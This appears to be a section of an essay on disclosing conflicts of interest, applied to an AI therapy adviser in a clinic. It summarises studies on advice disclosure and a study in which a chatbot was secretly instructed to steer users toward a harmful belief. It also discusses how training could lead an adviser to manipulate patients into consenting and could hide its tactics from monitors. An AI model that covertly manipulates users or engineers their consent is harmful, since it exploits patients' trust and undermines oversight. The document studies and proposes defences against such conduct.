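When advisers recommended B and disclosed the conflict, choosers trusted the advice less but felt more obliged to follow it. In the first experiment, they also liked their choice less. Sah and colleagues compare them to people who give to a beggar they would have crossed the street to avoid. Four more experiments, in Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *Insinuation Anxiety*, suggest that people also worry that refusing advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation.

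In another experiment in *The Burden of Disclosure*, 77% of choosers took the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest. This fell to 60% when the experimenters disclosed it and the adviser knew, and to 43% when choosers believed the adviser didn't know about the disclosure. All three groups had similarly low trust in the advice, so the differences came mostly from social pressure.

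Some users of the therapy app Ash would like it to be proud of them, and they might find "I score higher if you agree" hard to ignore, even though people may feel less obliged to a program than to a stranger standing in front of them. The clinic can easily avoid this risk by having someone else explain the adviser's reward.

Patients who feel no pressure may still not use what they learn from a disclosure. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized field experiment in which patients received disclosures by mail. The letters informed them effectively, but the researchers concluded that disclosure can't be relied on to make patients account for a doctor's possible bias.

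### Warnings during a conversation with an AI

An interface can also disclose influence while it is happening. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer them toward a harmful belief without revealing its aim. For 238 participants, a notice after the chatbot's third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click to see the suspicious phrase, how it might influence them and the hidden incentive behind it.

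Participants with the interface moved 3.30 points toward the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.30 for those without it. The interface reduced people's trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. Participants offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and confronted the chatbot about its motives in under 5%. Smith and colleagues sensibly warn against treating ordinary engagement as consent to persuasion, as a developer might by arguing that users saw the warning and kept talking.

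Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming the tactic and incentive it would use, and the interface took its labels from that plan. When the researchers tried having a language model label tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance. The humans agreed only moderately with one another. A model that has become manipulative through training may not write such a plan, so this method of disclosure isn't yet available for the clinic's adviser.

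Every participant also talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim, so the study can't show whether the same warnings would scare people away from good advice. This matters when an adviser recommends the right treatment but misstates how certain it is. Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas bias in medicine is often unintentional. A tag that names a manipulative tactic and its hidden motive makes the adviser's intent almost that clear.

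### When the adviser asks for the consent

Suppose the clinic lets its adviser use a more persuasive style with patients who agree to it, and those patients then follow more of its recommendations. Each agreement raises the adviser's reward in every later consultation with that patient. If the adviser is also the one asking for consent, training will favor whichever way of asking gets the most patients to say yes, so their consent will result from the same kind of influence it was meant to authorize.

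Even if the adviser doesn't ask for consent itself, a clinic can optimize for agreement just as the adviser would, by trying ten consent screens and keeping the one most patients accept. The clinic should instead choose the screen by testing whether patients can afterward explain what the adviser's training rewarded and how to turn off its persuasive style.

An independent person or organization could write the disclosure and record the patient's answer. This would break the circle only if the developer had to share the reward and its own test results with them, since the failed attempt to label tactics from text suggests that transcripts alone won't reveal enough.

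A waiting period gives patients a chance to reconsider in private. In the lottery experiment, this lowered the share who chose the worse option after disclosure from 71% to 41%. The adviser must also stay silent during the wait, because any encouragement it sends would be another opportunity to persuade.

The clinic can protect patients who never read a disclosure by making plain advice the default. The adviser would give them the odds, the risks and the reasons for its recommendation, and would add praise or repeated reminders only if they asked. It could not make false statements about risk even if a patient asked for them. Some patients who would benefit from being pushed will never ask. But this default makes the clinic, which knows what the adviser's training rewarded, responsible for obtaining consent, instead of requiring patients to discover the influence and object to it.
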